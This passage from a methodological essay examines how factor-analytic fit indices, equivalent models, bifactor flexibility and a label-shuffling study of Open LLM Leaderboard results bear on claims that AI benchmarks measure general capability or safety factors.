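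The same three correlations are also consistent with general safety being only a weighted average of the factors. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, illustrates the difference with organisations. Technological, managerial and learning capabilities might all reflect one general capability, or they might be separate resources that together make up what we call capability. Calculating an average places no conditions on how the factors correlate, so it cannot worsen the fit. A developer who believed that general safety causes the three factors would expect improving it to raise all of them, whereas under the averaging version, "improving general safety" just means improving at least one.

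### Rotation

Exploratory factor analysis has equivalents of its own, and there are infinitely many of them. In the equation x = Lf + e, the loadings and factors enter only through the product Lf. A researcher can therefore multiply the loadings by any invertible k-by-k matrix T and multiply the factors by its inverse:

Lf = (LT)(T⁻¹f)

The new loadings and factors differ from the old ones, but their product is the same for every AI model, and so are the implied covariances. The operation is called rotation because, with two uncorrelated factors, it amounts to turning a pair of axes on a sheet of paper by any angle while the points stay where they are. Rotation is also why the earlier model with eight benchmarks and three factors counts as having only 29 parameters. It has 24 loadings and 8 error variances, or 32 numbers, but the software has to fix three of them arbitrarily to stop the axes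 from turning.

Take six imaginary benchmarks, three on refusing harmful requests and three on truthfulness. Benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.58 and benchmarks on different subjects at 0.40. All of the following solutions reproduce these correlations, apart from rounding:

| Solution | Loadings of the refusal benchmarks | Loadings of the truthfulness benchmarks | Correlation between the factors |
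|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 | 0 |
| Two factors that every benchmark shares | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 | 0 |
| One factor for each subject | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 | 0.69 |

A researcher who saw only the top row might report a strong general safety factor and a weaker one that separates models better at refusing from models better at telling the truth. The bottom row has the same evidence behind it, but a researcher who saw only that row would probably report that refusal and truthfulness are distinct but related.

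Software normally rotates the factors so that each benchmark loads heavily on one and lightly on the rest, which makes the factors easier to name. This convention is reasonable, but the preference for simple loadings comes from the researchers. Even if every safety benchmark depended on several dispositions at once, the software would still rotate the factors towards simple loadings as far as the correlations allowed.

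Confirmatory analysis avoids this problem if the researcher fixes enough loadings at zero, because rotating the axes would make those loadings nonzero. Fixing the truthfulness benchmarks' loadings on the refusal factor at zero, and the refusal benchmarks' loadings on the truthfulness factor, would rule out every row of the table except the bottom one. The fit would then be a fair test of whether those zeros suit the data, but equivalent models with a second-order factor or reversed arrows would remain.

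### Bonds, classes and networks

In every example so far, the rival models contain factors, or at least a few variables connected by arrows. Other equivalent models have no factor, in the sense of a single quantity that AI models have more or less of.

The oldest example comes from the dispute over general intelligence. Spearman (1904) noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and that the correlations followed a regular pattern, the same one as the equal products in the earlier example with four benchmarks. He explained the correlations with a single general factor. Thomson (1916) used artificial test scores made from dice throws to show that the pattern can appear without a general factor. He supposed that the mind has very many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his model, two tests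 correlate because their samples overlap.

The arithmetic is simple. Imagine 10,000 independent bonds of equal importance. Test 1 draws on 6,400 of them and test 2 on 4,900, chosen at random. We would expect 64% of test 2's bonds to be in test 1's sample as well, which is 3,136 bonds. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

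3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56

The one-factor model gives benchmarks 1 and 2 the same correlation, 0.56, which is the product of their loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. Each loading is the square root of the share of bonds that the corresponding test samples (√0.64 = 0.8 and √0.49 = 0.7). Two more tests that sample 36% and 25% of the bonds would behave like the benchmarks with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, and a one-factor model would fit all four tests perfectly, apart from small chance variations in how the samples overlap.

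A Thomson-style reading of safety scores might say that an AI model picks up thousands of small, independent reactions during training, for instance to the names of particular poisons, to requests that begin with "hypothetically", or to questions about a private person's address. Each benchmark would trigger some of these reactions, with broader benchmarks triggering more, so models that have acquired more reactions would score higher on all the benchmarks. A factor analysis would then return one strong factor that someone could name "harmlessness". But there would be no single disposition for developers to strengthen, and a model with a high score could still lack the reaction needed for some new kind of request.

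Molenaar and von Eye (1994) examined another assumption, that a factor is a matter of degree. They showed that a model with k continuous factors and a model with k + 1 separate classes can imply the same covariances. The simplest case has one factor and two classes. Let f in the equation x₁ = 0.8f + e₁ take only two values, +1 for half of the AI models and −1 for the other half. It still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so every entry in the implied matrix is unchanged. The two classes differ on average by 1.6 standard deviations on benchmark 1, but the AI models within a class do not differ in any common disposition.

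For safety benchmarks, the two classes might be models that had thorough refusal training and models that did not. It would then be a mistake to report that one model has "more" of the refusal factor than another in the same class, because the differences within a class are noise and peculiarities of each benchmark. Similarly, three factors could represent four families of AI models, perhaps from four developers with different training methods.

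The scores contain more information than their covariances, so a researcher who looks at the distributions has some chance of telling two classes from a continuous factor. Chi-square and the fit indices cannot help with this. On benchmark 1, scores within each class would have a standard deviation of 0.6, so with normally distributed errors, a histogram of all the models' scores would show two humps. On a benchmark with a loading of 0.5, the classes would overlap too much for the humps to appear.

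A third possibility is that the items affect one another directly. Psychologists have proposed this for depression, in which poor sleep can cause tiredness and tiredness can cause poor concentration, without a single underlying quantity that causes all three. Marsman and colleagues (2018) proved that a common network model for pass/fail items, the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, is equivalent to certain item response theory (IRT) models. Score each item xᵢ as +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. In the simplest version of the network, the probability of a whole pattern of responses is proportional to

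exp(Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The first sum runs over the items and contains each item's own tendency towards a pass. The second runs over pairs of items, and aᵢaⱼ is the strength of the tie between items i and j, which makes matching responses more likely. There is no latent variable in this formula. However, up to a constant, the second sum is half the square of s = Σ aᵢxᵢ, and exp(s²/2) is also the average of exp(sθ) when θ follows a standard normal distribution. Making that substitution introduces a θ, and once θ is known, the items no longer depend on one another. Each item's probability of a pass becomes

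σ(2(aᵢθ + bᵢ))

This is the IRT equation from earlier in different notation, with discrimination 2aᵢ. For example, a network might have three items with no tendency of their own and a tie of 0.25 between each pair. It gives an AI model a 24% chance of passing all three items, a 24% chance of failing all three, and a 9% chance of each of the six mixed patterns. An IRT model with discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0 gives the same percentages if θ has a suitable distribution across AI models. Networks with a less uniform pattern of ties correspond to IRT models with several latent variables.

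This equivalence covers the probability of every response pattern, unlike the one between factors and classes, so distributions or more complicated statistics of the same responses would not distinguish the models. Kruasom mentions networks of direct influence for the same reason, as one of several structures that can resemble a common factor even when the fit is acceptable.

If the network model applies to an AI model, the direct influence between benchmark items would have to occur during training. Researchers normally put each prompt to the AI model in a separate conversation, so its response to one prompt cannot cause its response to the next. For example, training an AI model to refuse requests for bomb recipes might make it refuse questions about fertiliser, which might in turn make it refuse questions about farm chemicals. Refusals would then correlate across all three subjects because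 they had spread from one to the next. If a developer undid the refusals about fertiliser, responses on the neighbouring subjects would probably change as well. Under the one-factor model, a change that affected only the fertiliser items would leave the other responses the same.

### Replies to the equivalence argument

Researchers who use structural equation models have known about equivalent models for decades, and Tomarken and Waller (2003) put them first in a list of seven problems with well-fitting models. Many researchers nevertheless think critics overstate the problem of equivalent models.

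One reply is that most equivalent models are implausible. The psychology blog Replication Index calls it "nonsense" to say that the arrows in models of correlational data are arbitrary, because researchers know things about the variables before they fit a model. For instance, twin studies show that extraversion is partly heritable, which makes some causal accounts of extraversion and well-being more reasonable than others. Li and Singh relied on this kind of knowledge when they excluded every model in which students' interest in physics affected their gender. Some equivalent models are also harmless because they only restate the same theory, such as one that doubles a factor's scale and halves its loadings.

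Individual coefficients can also help researchers choose between equivalent models because, as Breckler noted, they may differ even when overall fit is the same. In the published model from the study of attitudes and behaviour, the effect of beliefs on behaviour was not reliably different from zero. Every connection was reliable in the two rival models Breckler considered, which is a mild reason to prefer them.

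This reply is right about many cases, and researchers can't reasonably be expected to refute every model that a rule can generate. But it means that researchers must use background knowledge to choose among equivalent models. Good fit supports a particular causal account only to the extent that they already have grounds to dismiss its equivalents. Those grounds are often weaker than they seem, since MacCallum and colleagues found that many equivalents were reasonable explanations that the original researchers had not considered. The grounds are weaker still for safety benchmarks. Personality psychologists can draw on decades of twin studies, but there is no comparable body of results on whether an AI model's honesty and harmlessness have a common cause, and Bean and colleagues found that benchmark designers often don't define such properties clearly.

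Another reply is that researchers can use time order or experiments to exclude equivalent models. Outside knowledge about one arrow can also settle others. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that A happened before B, so that A must affect B and not the reverse. The arrow between B and C must then point to C, because if it pointed to B, A and C would form a v-structure, and the model would wrongly imply that they are uncorrelated. Rahmadi and colleagues built this reasoning into their software, which lets researchers rule out particular arrows in advance and works out which others follow.

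The order of measurement is a less reliable guide to what causes what. Breckler discusses a study that measured men's attitudes and sexual arousal first and their aggression against women several days later. The delay did not exclude most of the 26 or more equivalent models, because the attitudes and the aggression could both have existed long before anyone measured them. If the researcher had measured aggression first, the same sort of analysis might have supported arrows in the opposite direction. The problem is extreme for benchmark scores, because researchers test AI models that are already finished, often all in the same week. The order of those tests doesn't show what caused what during training.

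Experiments are a better way to choose between models that fit equally well. Li and Singh suggest one set of experiments that changes how much recognition students receive and another that changes their confidence, to see what happens to the other variables. Researchers who study AI models can do this more easily, because they can retrain a model and test it again. But relying on experiments also means giving up the inference from fit to meaning, because the evidence comes from the experiment and the original model's fit adds little to it. An experiment also rules out only the rival models that predict a different result. If refusal training raised scores on six benchmarks, the cause could be a single disposition or Thomson's bonds, because broad training could strengthen thousands of separate reactions at once. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train a model on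 a narrow set of requests and see whether the effect extended to others.

The broadest reply is that underdetermination affects every science. Philosophers have long argued that any body of evidence is compatible with more than one theory, yet physicists and biologists still draw conclusions. If equivalent models were reason enough to distrust factor analysis, they would seem to be reason to distrust the other sciences too.

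Equivalent models imply the same covariance matrices, so collecting more of the same data cannot show which one is true. Researchers can write down these rivals in a few minutes by following a rule. Rival theories in physics, by contrast, usually make different predictions about something that physicists could observe, even if they have not yet observed it. Critics are not saying that researchers can never know which model is true. But physicists do not accept a theory just because one equation fits well. They also test it in new settings and against different kinds of measurement, and few factor analyses of benchmarks include such tests.

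Researchers can still draw conclusions that hold in every equivalent model. In the example with six benchmarks, every rotation has two dimensions, and its factors account for 58% of each benchmark's variance. A researcher can report both findings without choosing a rotation, but cannot report that a general safety factor exists, because that factor appears in only one of the table's three rows.

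## Flexible models that fit even when benchmark labels are shuffled

Equivalent models fit every data set equally well. When two models are not equivalent, the one that fits better may be closer to the truth, or it may be able to fit more patterns of correlations. Statisticians call this ability fitting propensity. Roberts and Pashler wanted readers to know which results a theory could not have fitted, and there are few such results for a factor model with a high fitting propensity.

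Adding free parameters usually raises a model's fitting propensity, and indices such as RMSEA and TLI correct for the number of parameters. But fitting propensity also depends on the form of the model's equations. Bonifay (2016), in *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models*, compares y = x + b and y = e^(bx), each with one adjustable number, b. Changing b in the first equation only moves a straight line up or down. Changing b in the second produces curves that rise steeply or gently, stay flat or fall, so the second equation can fit many more sets of points.

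### Fitting models to random data

Researchers can measure a model's fitting propensity by fitting it to randomly generated data. Bonifay and Cai (2017) did this with 1,000 random data sets in *On the complexity of item response theory models*. Each data set had seven pass/fail items, which allow 128 answer patterns, and each pattern received a random share of 10,000 simulated test-takers.

Bonifay and Cai compared five models. One was a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general factor shared by all items and a narrower factor shared only by its own group, with all factors uncorrelated. Another was a two-factor exploratory model, and two were diagnostic models, which classify test-takers by whether they have particular skills. These four models each had 20 free parameters. The fifth had only one factor but 21 parameters, because it included a guessing parameter for every item.

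The exploratory model had a misfit per test-taker of 0.05 or less in 79% of the random data sets, and the bifactor model did in about 64%. The two diagnostic models reached that level in about 5%, and the one-factor model in only 2%, even though it had the most parameters. Bonifay and Cai concluded that researchers should consider a model's functional form as well as its fit when choosing between models.

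Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended the method to models common in factor analysis. They generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables and fitted three bifactor models, which divided the variables into three, four or five groups. Each model had 48 free parameters. The three-group model met a fixed threshold of fit in 41.7% of the matrices, compared with 35.0% for the four-group model and 29.6% for the five-group model.

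A group factor can explain only the correlations within its own group, so larger groups give the model more ways to fit whatever correlations occur. Sixteen variables form 120 pairs. Groups of six, five and five variables contain 15 + 10 + 10 = 35 of those pairs, whereas five smaller groups contain only 18. The general factor alone has to account for the rest.

The same experiment compared a bifactor model with a two-factor exploratory model, both with 47 parameters. The exploratory model met the threshold in 43.5% of the matrices and the bifactor model in 31.4%. Researchers present bifactor models as tests of a theory and exploratory models as a search for whatever pattern is there, yet in 6.8% of the matrices only the bifactor model met the threshold.

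Bader and Moshagen argued in 2022 that the number of parameters in common factor models, more than their form, explains most of the differences in their fitting propensity, and that RMSEA and TLI therefore allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues reply that this study compared models with different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of form. They also object that it used only positive correlations and, in its second simulation, discarded between 33% and 78% of the random matrices because the software failed to find a stable solution for at least one model.

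The restriction to positive correlations seems reasonable for benchmarks, since scores on different benchmarks usually correlate positively. Neither side found that factor models routinely pass the conventional cutoffs on random data. Bader and Moshagen reported acceptable values for only a tiny proportion of their matrices, and Bonifay and colleagues used an arbitrary threshold. A CFI of 0.97 for a bifactor model therefore reflects some real pattern in the correlations. The experiments with random data cast doubt on the narrower inference from the bifactor model's better fit to the existence of its general and group factors.

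### Why bifactor models often win

A bifactor model resembles the second-order model from the previous section, but the second-order model is stricter because its general factor affects the items only through the group factors. Suppose a group factor loads 0.866 on the general factor, and two items load 0.8 and 0.6 on the group factor. The general factor then affects the items with strengths of 0.69 and 0.52, and the part of the group factor that the general factor does not explain affects them with strengths of 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio of general to specific influence is 1.73 for both items, and it must be the same for every item in the group.

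A bifactor model lets each item have its own ratio of general to specific loading. If an item shares some wording with items in another group, the software can raise its general loading and lower its specific one to fit the extra correlations. A second-order model cannot make this adjustment, so it fits worse, even if the shared wording is trivial and the model otherwise describes the groups correctly.

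Simulations show that fit indices can lead researchers to the wrong model. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019) generated data from a model with correlated factors and no bifactor structure, and added minor features that the fitted models did not include. Fit indices still often favored the bifactor model. The study recommends comparing models on whether their factors make sense and how useful they are for the purpose at hand.

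The simulation addressed a dispute in psychiatry. Since 2014, hundreds of studies have reported a "p factor", a general tendency towards mental disorder, and according to Bonifay and colleagues most rely on the good fit of bifactor models. Researchers have treated this repeated good fit as replication, even though the loadings differed markedly between studies and some specific factors had zero or negative loadings. Bifactor models also tend to fit better than second-order models in intelligence research. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues list three competing explanations: the bifactor model may be close to the truth, the fit indices may be biased towards it, or the data may come from a network of direct influences like those in the previous section.

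### Six structures for one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI benchmarks, using results for more than 4,000 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its six benchmarks test capabilities, not safety: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MuSR (multistep reasoning without strict logic), MATH Level 5 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

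Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures:

- independent factors, with one factor for each benchmark and no correlations between them
- a single general factor for all items
- a second-order model, with a general factor above the six benchmark factors
- six benchmark factors that may correlate freely
- a bifactor model, with a general factor and six uncorrelated benchmark factors
- a correlated bifactor model, which also lets the six benchmark factors correlate with one another

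The benchmarks together have more than 20,000 items, too many to analyse at once. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the correlations among those items, and repeated the procedure 400 times with new items. A result that depended on a few unusual questions would not have appeared consistently across the draws.

The bifactor model had a median RMSEA of 0.05, a CFI of 0.80 and an SRMR of 0.12. By the usual conventions, the RMSEA is acceptable, but the CFI is too low and the SRMR is above the limit of 0.08. In the invented example with eight benchmarks, the CFI was acceptable but the RMSEA was not.

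The difference comes largely from the degrees of freedom. If a draw has five items from each benchmark, its 30 items have 435 correlations and the bifactor model has 60 loadings, which leaves 375 degrees of freedom. With the same total misfit but only the 7 degrees of freedom in the earlier example, RMSEA would be about 0.37.

Hardy and colleagues caution against fixed cutoffs and note that, with so many AI models and items, trivial errors can inflate RMSEA. That would explain a poor RMSEA, but here RMSEA looks good. The low CFI and high SRMR suggest that the bifactor model leaves much of the correlation unexplained. A separate check of individual item pairs supports this, since all six structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

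The correlated bifactor model fitted best on every index, with a median RMSEA of 0.04, a CFI of 0.86 and an SRMR of 0.10. The independent-factors model fitted much worse, with a CFI of 0.31. A researcher who chose by fit alone would therefore have picked the most flexible of the six structures.

### Shuffling the labels

Hardy and colleagues repeated each analysis with false labels to find out how much of the fit came from the models' flexibility. They kept the number of items in each group the same but assigned items to groups at random, so a group labeled "MATH" might contain history questions, instructions to follow and only one mathematics problem. If a structure fits well because the benchmarks measure different things, it should fit much worse after this shuffling.

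The table gives their estimates from a regression that pools all the draws, which is why the values differ somewhat from the medians above. Each shuffled value is the estimate with real labels plus the estimated effect of shuffling.

| Structure | CFI, real labels | CFI, shuffled labels | RMSEA, real labels | RMSEA, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
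| One general factor | 0.760 | no groups to shuffle | 0.059 | no groups to shuffle |
| Second-order | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Shuffling the labels lowered the correlated bifactor model's CFI only from 0.886 to 0.869, which was still higher than the ordinary bifactor model's CFI with the real groups. Every model except independent factors had an RMSEA within the usual limit of 0.06 after shuffling. A researcher who had accidentally mislabeled the items could have reported the bifactor model's RMSEA of 0.058 as a good fit.

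Most of this pattern follows from the models' equations. If the six benchmark factors in the correlated-factors model correlate almost perfectly, they behave as a single factor, whatever the labels are. Shuffling therefore cannot make that model reproduce the correlations worse than one general factor does. The same is true of the bifactor model, because the software can set all the group loadings to zero and keep only the general factor.

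The correlated bifactor model is even less sensitive to shuffled labels. If its six group factors correlate perfectly with one another, they merge into a second factor that affects every item. The general factor and this second factor, whose loadings are freely estimated, form a two-factor exploratory model in which the group labels no longer matter. The correlated bifactor model can therefore always fit at least as closely as a two-factor exploratory model, even with random groups.

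The independent-factors model sets every correlation between groups to zero, so in a draw of 30 items it can reproduce correlations only for the 60 pairs that share a group. With the real labels, those pairs include many of the strongest correlations. Shuffling the labels scatters each benchmark's items across groups, and the model's CFI drops by two thirds.

A model with one general factor needs no labels, so it can serve as a baseline. The bifactor model's CFI is higher than the baseline's by 0.083 with real labels and by 0.037 with shuffled labels, so about 45% of its advantage remains when the groups mean nothing. For the correlated bifactor model, about 87% remains. The rest of the advantage depends on the labels, and shuffling had a statistically significant effect for every structure with groups. Items from the same benchmark therefore have something in common beyond the general factor.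 This may be the benchmark's subject, but the items also share a format and a scoring method.

### Predicting responses the model has not seen

A flexible model can fit its data closely by capturing chance patterns that will not recur. Hardy and colleagues therefore also tested how well each structure predicted responses they had held out. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen fail. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

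The bifactor model had the highest median AUC, at 0.91. The correlated bifactor model fit best, but its median AUC was only 0.58, and the correlated-factors model's was 0.55. The gap between the two bifactor models is smaller but still large in weighted averages across the draws, at 0.95 for the bifactor model and 0.77 for the correlated bifactor model.

The results are more mixed for mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual responses. Its median was 0.24 for both bifactor models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the structures within each draw, the correlated bifactor model did slightly better than the ordinary one. But in the estimates that pool all the draws, it was clearly worse, at 0.32 against 0.21. The evidence that the correlated model overfits is therefore fairly strong but not entirely consistent.

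Surprisingly, the independent-factors model predicted almost as well as the bifactor model. Its median AUC was 0.90, even though its CFI was only 0.31 and it assumes that the six benchmarks have nothing in common. Apparently, an AI model's other answers on a benchmark are enough to predict its held-out answers on the same benchmark, without a general factor. Held-out prediction is therefore little evidence that a general factor exists, though it is a good reason to prefer the bifactor model to its more flexible variant. The evidence for some common influence comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which the independent-factors model cannot reproduce.

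### The case for the bifactor model

Hardy and colleagues sensibly prefer the bifactor model because it balances fit, prediction, parsimony and ease of interpretation. The correlated bifactor model fits better, but they use it only to see how far flexibility can improve the fit. They expect larger sets of items to favor it even more, but they would regard that as a statistical artifact of fitting noisy data with a more flexible model.

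They also note that several checks agree. In likelihood ratio tests and similar comparisons, which measure whether a more complex model improves the fit by more than chance would, the bifactor model beat every simpler structure in all 400 draws. However, the correlated bifactor model also beat the bifactor model in every draw. With thousands of AI models in the sample, such tests would nearly always favor the more complex model. The general factor's stability across different sets of items is better evidence, because it shows that the factor does not depend on a handful of questions.

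The benchmark factors are less reliable than the general factor. Hardy and colleagues estimated each factor's reliability, meaning the share of the differences in AI models' estimated positions that is not noise. In the bifactor model, median reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor, 0.62 for the MATH factor, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. Each draw used only a few items, which lowers reliability, so longer tests would probably raise these numbers. But at this length, a researcher could not say much about how an AI model differs from others on the GPQA factor after accounting for the general factor.

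Together, the checks make it hard to attribute the results to the models' flexibility alone. The six benchmarks share a good deal of variation, and their labels carry some further information. Hardy and colleagues go further, calling the general factor "real and stable" and describing it as general capability. Yet they also write that "model selection is not ontology" and that the factor's meaning depends on the items and how they are scored. They add that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate general factors, and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

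None of the checks tests one interpretation of the general factor against another. The factor might be reasoning ability, or it might largely reflect the size of the AI models, with which it correlates strongly. It could also come from Thomson's bonds, if items from the same benchmark share more bonds than items from different benchmarks do. In each case, the general factor could be stable across draws, real labels would fit better than shuffled ones, and the bifactor model could predict held-out answers well.

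The interpretation matters for anyone who uses the rankings. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the AI models by their estimated positions on the general factor, after adjusting for features such as model size and who had submitted them. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top 10% remained in the top 10%. A developer choosing among the leading models would need evidence from outside the leaderboard to know whether the new ranking is closer to their actual capability.

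## The dispute over cutoffs for acceptable fit

Researchers who report that a factor model fits well usually mean that its fit indices meet conventional cutoffs: a CFI and TLI of at least about 0.95, an RMSEA of at most about 0.06, and an SRMR of at most about 0.08. These cutoffs come from a single simulation study, Hu and Bentler's *Cutoff criteria for fit indexes in covariance structure analysis* (1999). McNeish (2023) counted 111,296 citations of the study on Google Scholar and wrote that its guidelines have essentially come to determine what behavioural scientists consider good or bad measurement.

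### Hu and Bentler's simulations

Hu and Bentler simulated populations with known factor models. They drew random samples from each population, fitted the true model and some deliberately wrong ones, and looked for fit index cutoffs that would reject the wrong models and keep the true one.

Sivo, Fan and colleagues (2006) describe the design, which they partly replicated, in *The Search for “Optimal” Cutoff Properties*. Each population had 15 variables, five for each of three factors. The main loadings were between 0.70 and 0.80, and the factors correlated at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The samples ranged from 150 to 5,000 cases, and the data followed seven distributions, some normal and some not.

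Hu and Bentler built two kinds of error into their models. In the simple models, each variable loaded on one factor, and the wrong versions set one or two of the correlations between factors to zero. In the complex models, a few variables also loaded on a second factor, and the wrong versions left out one or two of these extra loadings. None of the four wrong models had too few factors or a general factor that did not exist, which are the errors that matter most when researchers argue about what a set of benchmarks measures.

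Hu and Bentler kept the number of variables, the number of factors and the size of the main loadings the same throughout. *What are the weaknesses of the current approaches to evaluate model fit?*, an online guide by Wolf, suggests that they might have been unable to recommend any fixed cutoffs if they had varied the loadings. Hu and Bentler warned readers against applying their cutoffs too widely. But *The Devil is Mainly in the Nuisance Parameters*, by Heene, Maraun and colleagues (2024), reports that when Jackson and colleagues reviewed published factor analyses in 2009, almost 60% used or cited the recommendations and few showed any sign of heeding the warning.

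### Marsh, Hau and Wen's objection

*In search of golden rules* (Marsh, Hau and Wen, 2004) argued that Hu and Bentler had treated fit indices as if they were significance tests. In their simulations, a cutoff succeeded when it rejected a wrong model. But researchers use fit indices because they think a slightly wrong model may be good enough. Many of the wrong models in the simulations fitted acceptably even by the new, stricter cutoffs, and Marsh and colleagues thought that rejecting such a model should count as a mistake.

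This confusion meant that a cutoff could become worse at detecting a wrong model as the amount of data increased. Suppose the cutoff is a CFI of 0.95, and a wrong model would have a CFI of 0.96 if researchers could test the whole population. In small samples the CFI varies a good deal, so it sometimes falls below 0.95 and the researchers reject the model. In samples of 5,000 it stays close to 0.96, so they accept the model almost every time. A significance test would become better at detecting the error as the sample grew. Marsh and colleagues pointed out that in Hu and Bentler's own results, the probability of rejecting wrong models fell substantially in larger samples.

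Sample size also affects how strict a cutoff should be. Sivo and colleagues looked for the strictest cutoffs that would still accept every correct model. For CFI, this cutoff rose from 0.95 with 150 cases to 0.98 with 500 and 0.99 with 1,000. For RMSEA, it fell from about 0.06 with 150 cases to about 0.02 with 2,500. The cutoffs varied little across the correct models, but all the models in the study were closely related to Hu and Bentler's. If the same cutoffs applied to the 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a CFI of 0.95 would be clear evidence that a factor model was wrong.

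Marsh and colleagues found the indices more useful for comparing nested models, where one model is a restricted version of the other, than for judging a single model. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* agrees that indices cause fewer problems when researchers use them to choose between candidate models. But comparison tends to favor the more flexible model. Researchers who followed this advice with the leaderboard data would have chosen the correlated bifactor model, which fitted almost as well with shuffled labels.

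### The reliability paradox

Whether a model meets a cutoff for acceptable fit can depend on its loadings, even when the error in the model stays the same. For example, suppose a researcher has four safety benchmarks, two on refusing harmful requests and two on truthfulness. Refusal and truthfulness are separate factors that correlate at 0.7, and each benchmark depends only on its own factor. The researcher wrongly fits a single factor to all four, which amounts to claiming that refusal and truthfulness correlate at 1.

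Suppose first that every loading is 0.9. Benchmarks on the same property then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and benchmarks on different properties correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567. There are two correlations of 0.81 and four of 0.567. The least-squares solution gives all four benchmarks the same loading, so the model implies the same correlation for every pair. The best value is the average:

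(2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.567) ÷ 6 = 0.648

This misses the two higher correlations by 0.162 and the four lower ones by 0.081. The model reproduces the four variances exactly, so

SRMR = √[(2 × 0.162² + 4 × 0.081²) ÷ 10] = 0.089

The SRMR is above 0.08, and the researcher rejects the model.

Now suppose that every loading is 0.5. The correlations are 0.25 and 0.175, their average is 0.20, and the model misses them by only 0.05 and 0.025:

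SRMR = √[(2 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.025²) ÷ 10] = 0.027

The researcher has made the same mistake about refusal and truthfulness, but the model easily meets the cutoffs. When benchmarks are noisy, the correlations between them are small, so even a wrong model cannot predict them badly. Methodologists call this the reliability paradox, because less reliable measures make a model appear to fit better.

The table gives the values that the one-factor model would approach in very large samples. RMSEA and CFI come from a maximum likelihood fit.

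| Loading of each benchmark | SRMR | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.946 |
| 0.45 | 0.022 | 0.058 | 0.952 |

With loadings of 0.5, the wrong model passes on SRMR and narrowly fails on the other two. With loadings of 0.45, it passes on all three, although the true factors explain only 20% of each benchmark's variance.

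The chi-square test has the same problem in small samples. With 134 AI models, chi-square would average about 78 if the loadings were 0.9, far above the 6.0 needed for rejection. If the loadings were 0.5, it would average only 3.5, and the researcher would usually keep the wrong model.

Hancock and Mueller described the paradox in 2011. In the same year, Heene, Hilbert and colleagues warned that larger unique variances (the variance in scores that the factors do not explain) can hide misfit in a confirmatory factor analysis. McNeish, An and Hancock (2018) found that an RMSEA of 0.06 can mean poor fit when loadings are around 0.40, while an RMSEA of 0.20 can mean acceptable fit when they are around 0.90. A developer who replaced noisy safety benchmarks with precise ones could therefore see a factor model go from passing to failing only because the new data revealed an error the model already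 had.

Moshagen and Auerswald (2018) replied in *On Congruence and Incongruence of Measures of Fit in Structural Equation Modeling* that the paradox depends on what one holds constant. The example above holds the substantive mistake constant, since the true correlation is always 0.7 and the model always treats it as 1, but the discrepancy F, from which software calculates RMSEA, falls from 0.57 to 0.011. Among models with the same F and df, RMSEA does not depend on the loadings.

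They also compared models with the same average residual. In these models, higher loadings raised RMSEA if the error was in the links between factors and indicators, but lowered it if the error was in the relations among the factors. A disagreement between RMSEA and SRMR may therefore help researchers locate the error in a model.

This reply is correct about what RMSEA measures, but it does not justify using fixed cutoffs to decide whether refusal and truthfulness are one property or two. That question depends on the difference between 0.7 and 1, and in the example F varies fifty-fold while that difference stays the same.

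### Benchmarks, degrees of freedom and numbers of factors

The SRMR also depends on the number of benchmarks. If the loadings in the example were all 0.8, the one-factor model would have an SRMR of 0.070 with two benchmarks per factor and 0.086 with five. Adding benchmarks of the same quality would make the model fail a cutoff it had passed.

Like Shi and colleagues, Kenny, Kaniskan and McCoach (2015) found that RMSEA often rejects correct models when the model has few degrees of freedom (df) and the sample is small. They recommended not computing RMSEA for models with few df, especially in small samples. For a correct model fitted to 134 AI models, RMSEA would exceed 0.06 in about 23% of samples if the model had 2 df, but in fewer than 2% if it had 50.

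Heene and colleagues call loadings and numbers of indicators nuisance parameters, because they affect whether a model passes the cutoff but have nothing to do with whether it is wrong. Their simulations tested how well fit indices detect errors in the relations among factors. They applied fixed cutoffs to the usual indices and to four newer ones that other methodologists had designed for this purpose. No index was entirely satisfactory at both rejecting wrong models and keeping correct ones.

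Errors in the relations among factors are easy to miss because most of a model's predictions concern how the factors relate to their indicators. In 2002, McDonald and Ho reviewed 14 published studies and found that the part of the model linking factors to their indicators usually fitted better than the part linking factors to one another, and that its good fit hid the other part's bad fit.

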